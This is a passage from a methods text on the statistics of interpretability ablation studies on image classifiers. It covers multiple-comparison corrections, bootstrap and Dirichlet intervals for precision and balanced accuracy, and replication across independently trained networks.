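| One unit, one class, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 6 | 12 points | 3 points |
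| 512 units, one class | 0.0001 | 15 | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| 512 units, 365 classes | 0.0000003 | 23 | 46 points | 11.5 points |

A study with a target class chosen in advance can therefore detect much smaller effects than one that searches all the classes. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the comparisons share images and their results are correlated. Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which accounts for these correlations, for tests with at least 30 items. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. It suits a first search for components that later experiments will test.

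No such correction can establish that an effect is specific to the component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that some effects are larger than chance but no larger than in a randomized network. With *B* random controls, the *p*-value can't be below 1/(*B* + 1), so the minimum is 0.5 with one random set of components and 0.048 with 20.

### Intervals for balanced accuracy, precision and contrasts

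Precision and contrasts have no standard error as simple as recall's, but researchers can estimate their uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the existing images, with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. They recompute the score, repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results. For an ablation, they should draw images separately within each class to keep the row totals fixed, and keep each image's labels from before and after the ablation together. If some images are related, such as frames from one video, they should draw them as a group. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

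Bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small classes. Bowyer and colleagues found this for F1, and Arawjo advises against nearly all forms of the bootstrap below 100 items. For scores based on the confusion matrix, Bowyer and colleagues instead add one to each count (TP, FP, FN and TN) and use the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over shares that add up to one. They draw plausible values of the four shares from it, calculate the score for each draw, and take the interval from those scores. The same method can compare a network before and after an ablation, using the shares of images kept, lost, gained and missed both times, separately for the target and for the other classes.

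The standard errors below come from approximate formulas. In case A of the worked example, balanced accuracy falls by 29.2 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the 100 target images, so adding images of other classes would hardly reduce it. Precision is 80 percent before and after, but its standard error grows from 3.6 to 7.8 points because the model still assigns the target's label to only 25 images. If the model assigned that label to only one of 1,000 test images, more than a third of bootstrap samples would omit that image, leaving precision undefined.

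The bootstrap also doesn't remove the bias in a maximum or a variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never included the correct value, zero, because resampling adds the sampling noise a second time. Bootstrap intervals for the worst-case contrast have a similar problem.

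### Variation between training runs

All these intervals describe one trained network. They can support a claim about a particular unit in that network, but not a general claim about networks of that type, such as that a few units carry most of what a scene classifier needs for each class. Retraining from different random weights produces different units, so unit 115 in one copy need not match unit 115 in another. A test of the general claim therefore has to repeat both the search for important units and the ablation in every copy.

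For such a claim, the sample size is the number of networks, not the number of images each one classifies. With five networks, the 95 percent interval for the average effect extends about 1.2 standard deviations to each side, and with three it extends about 2.5. If the drop in a class's recall had a standard deviation of 8 points across networks, the interval from three networks would extend about 20 points to each side.
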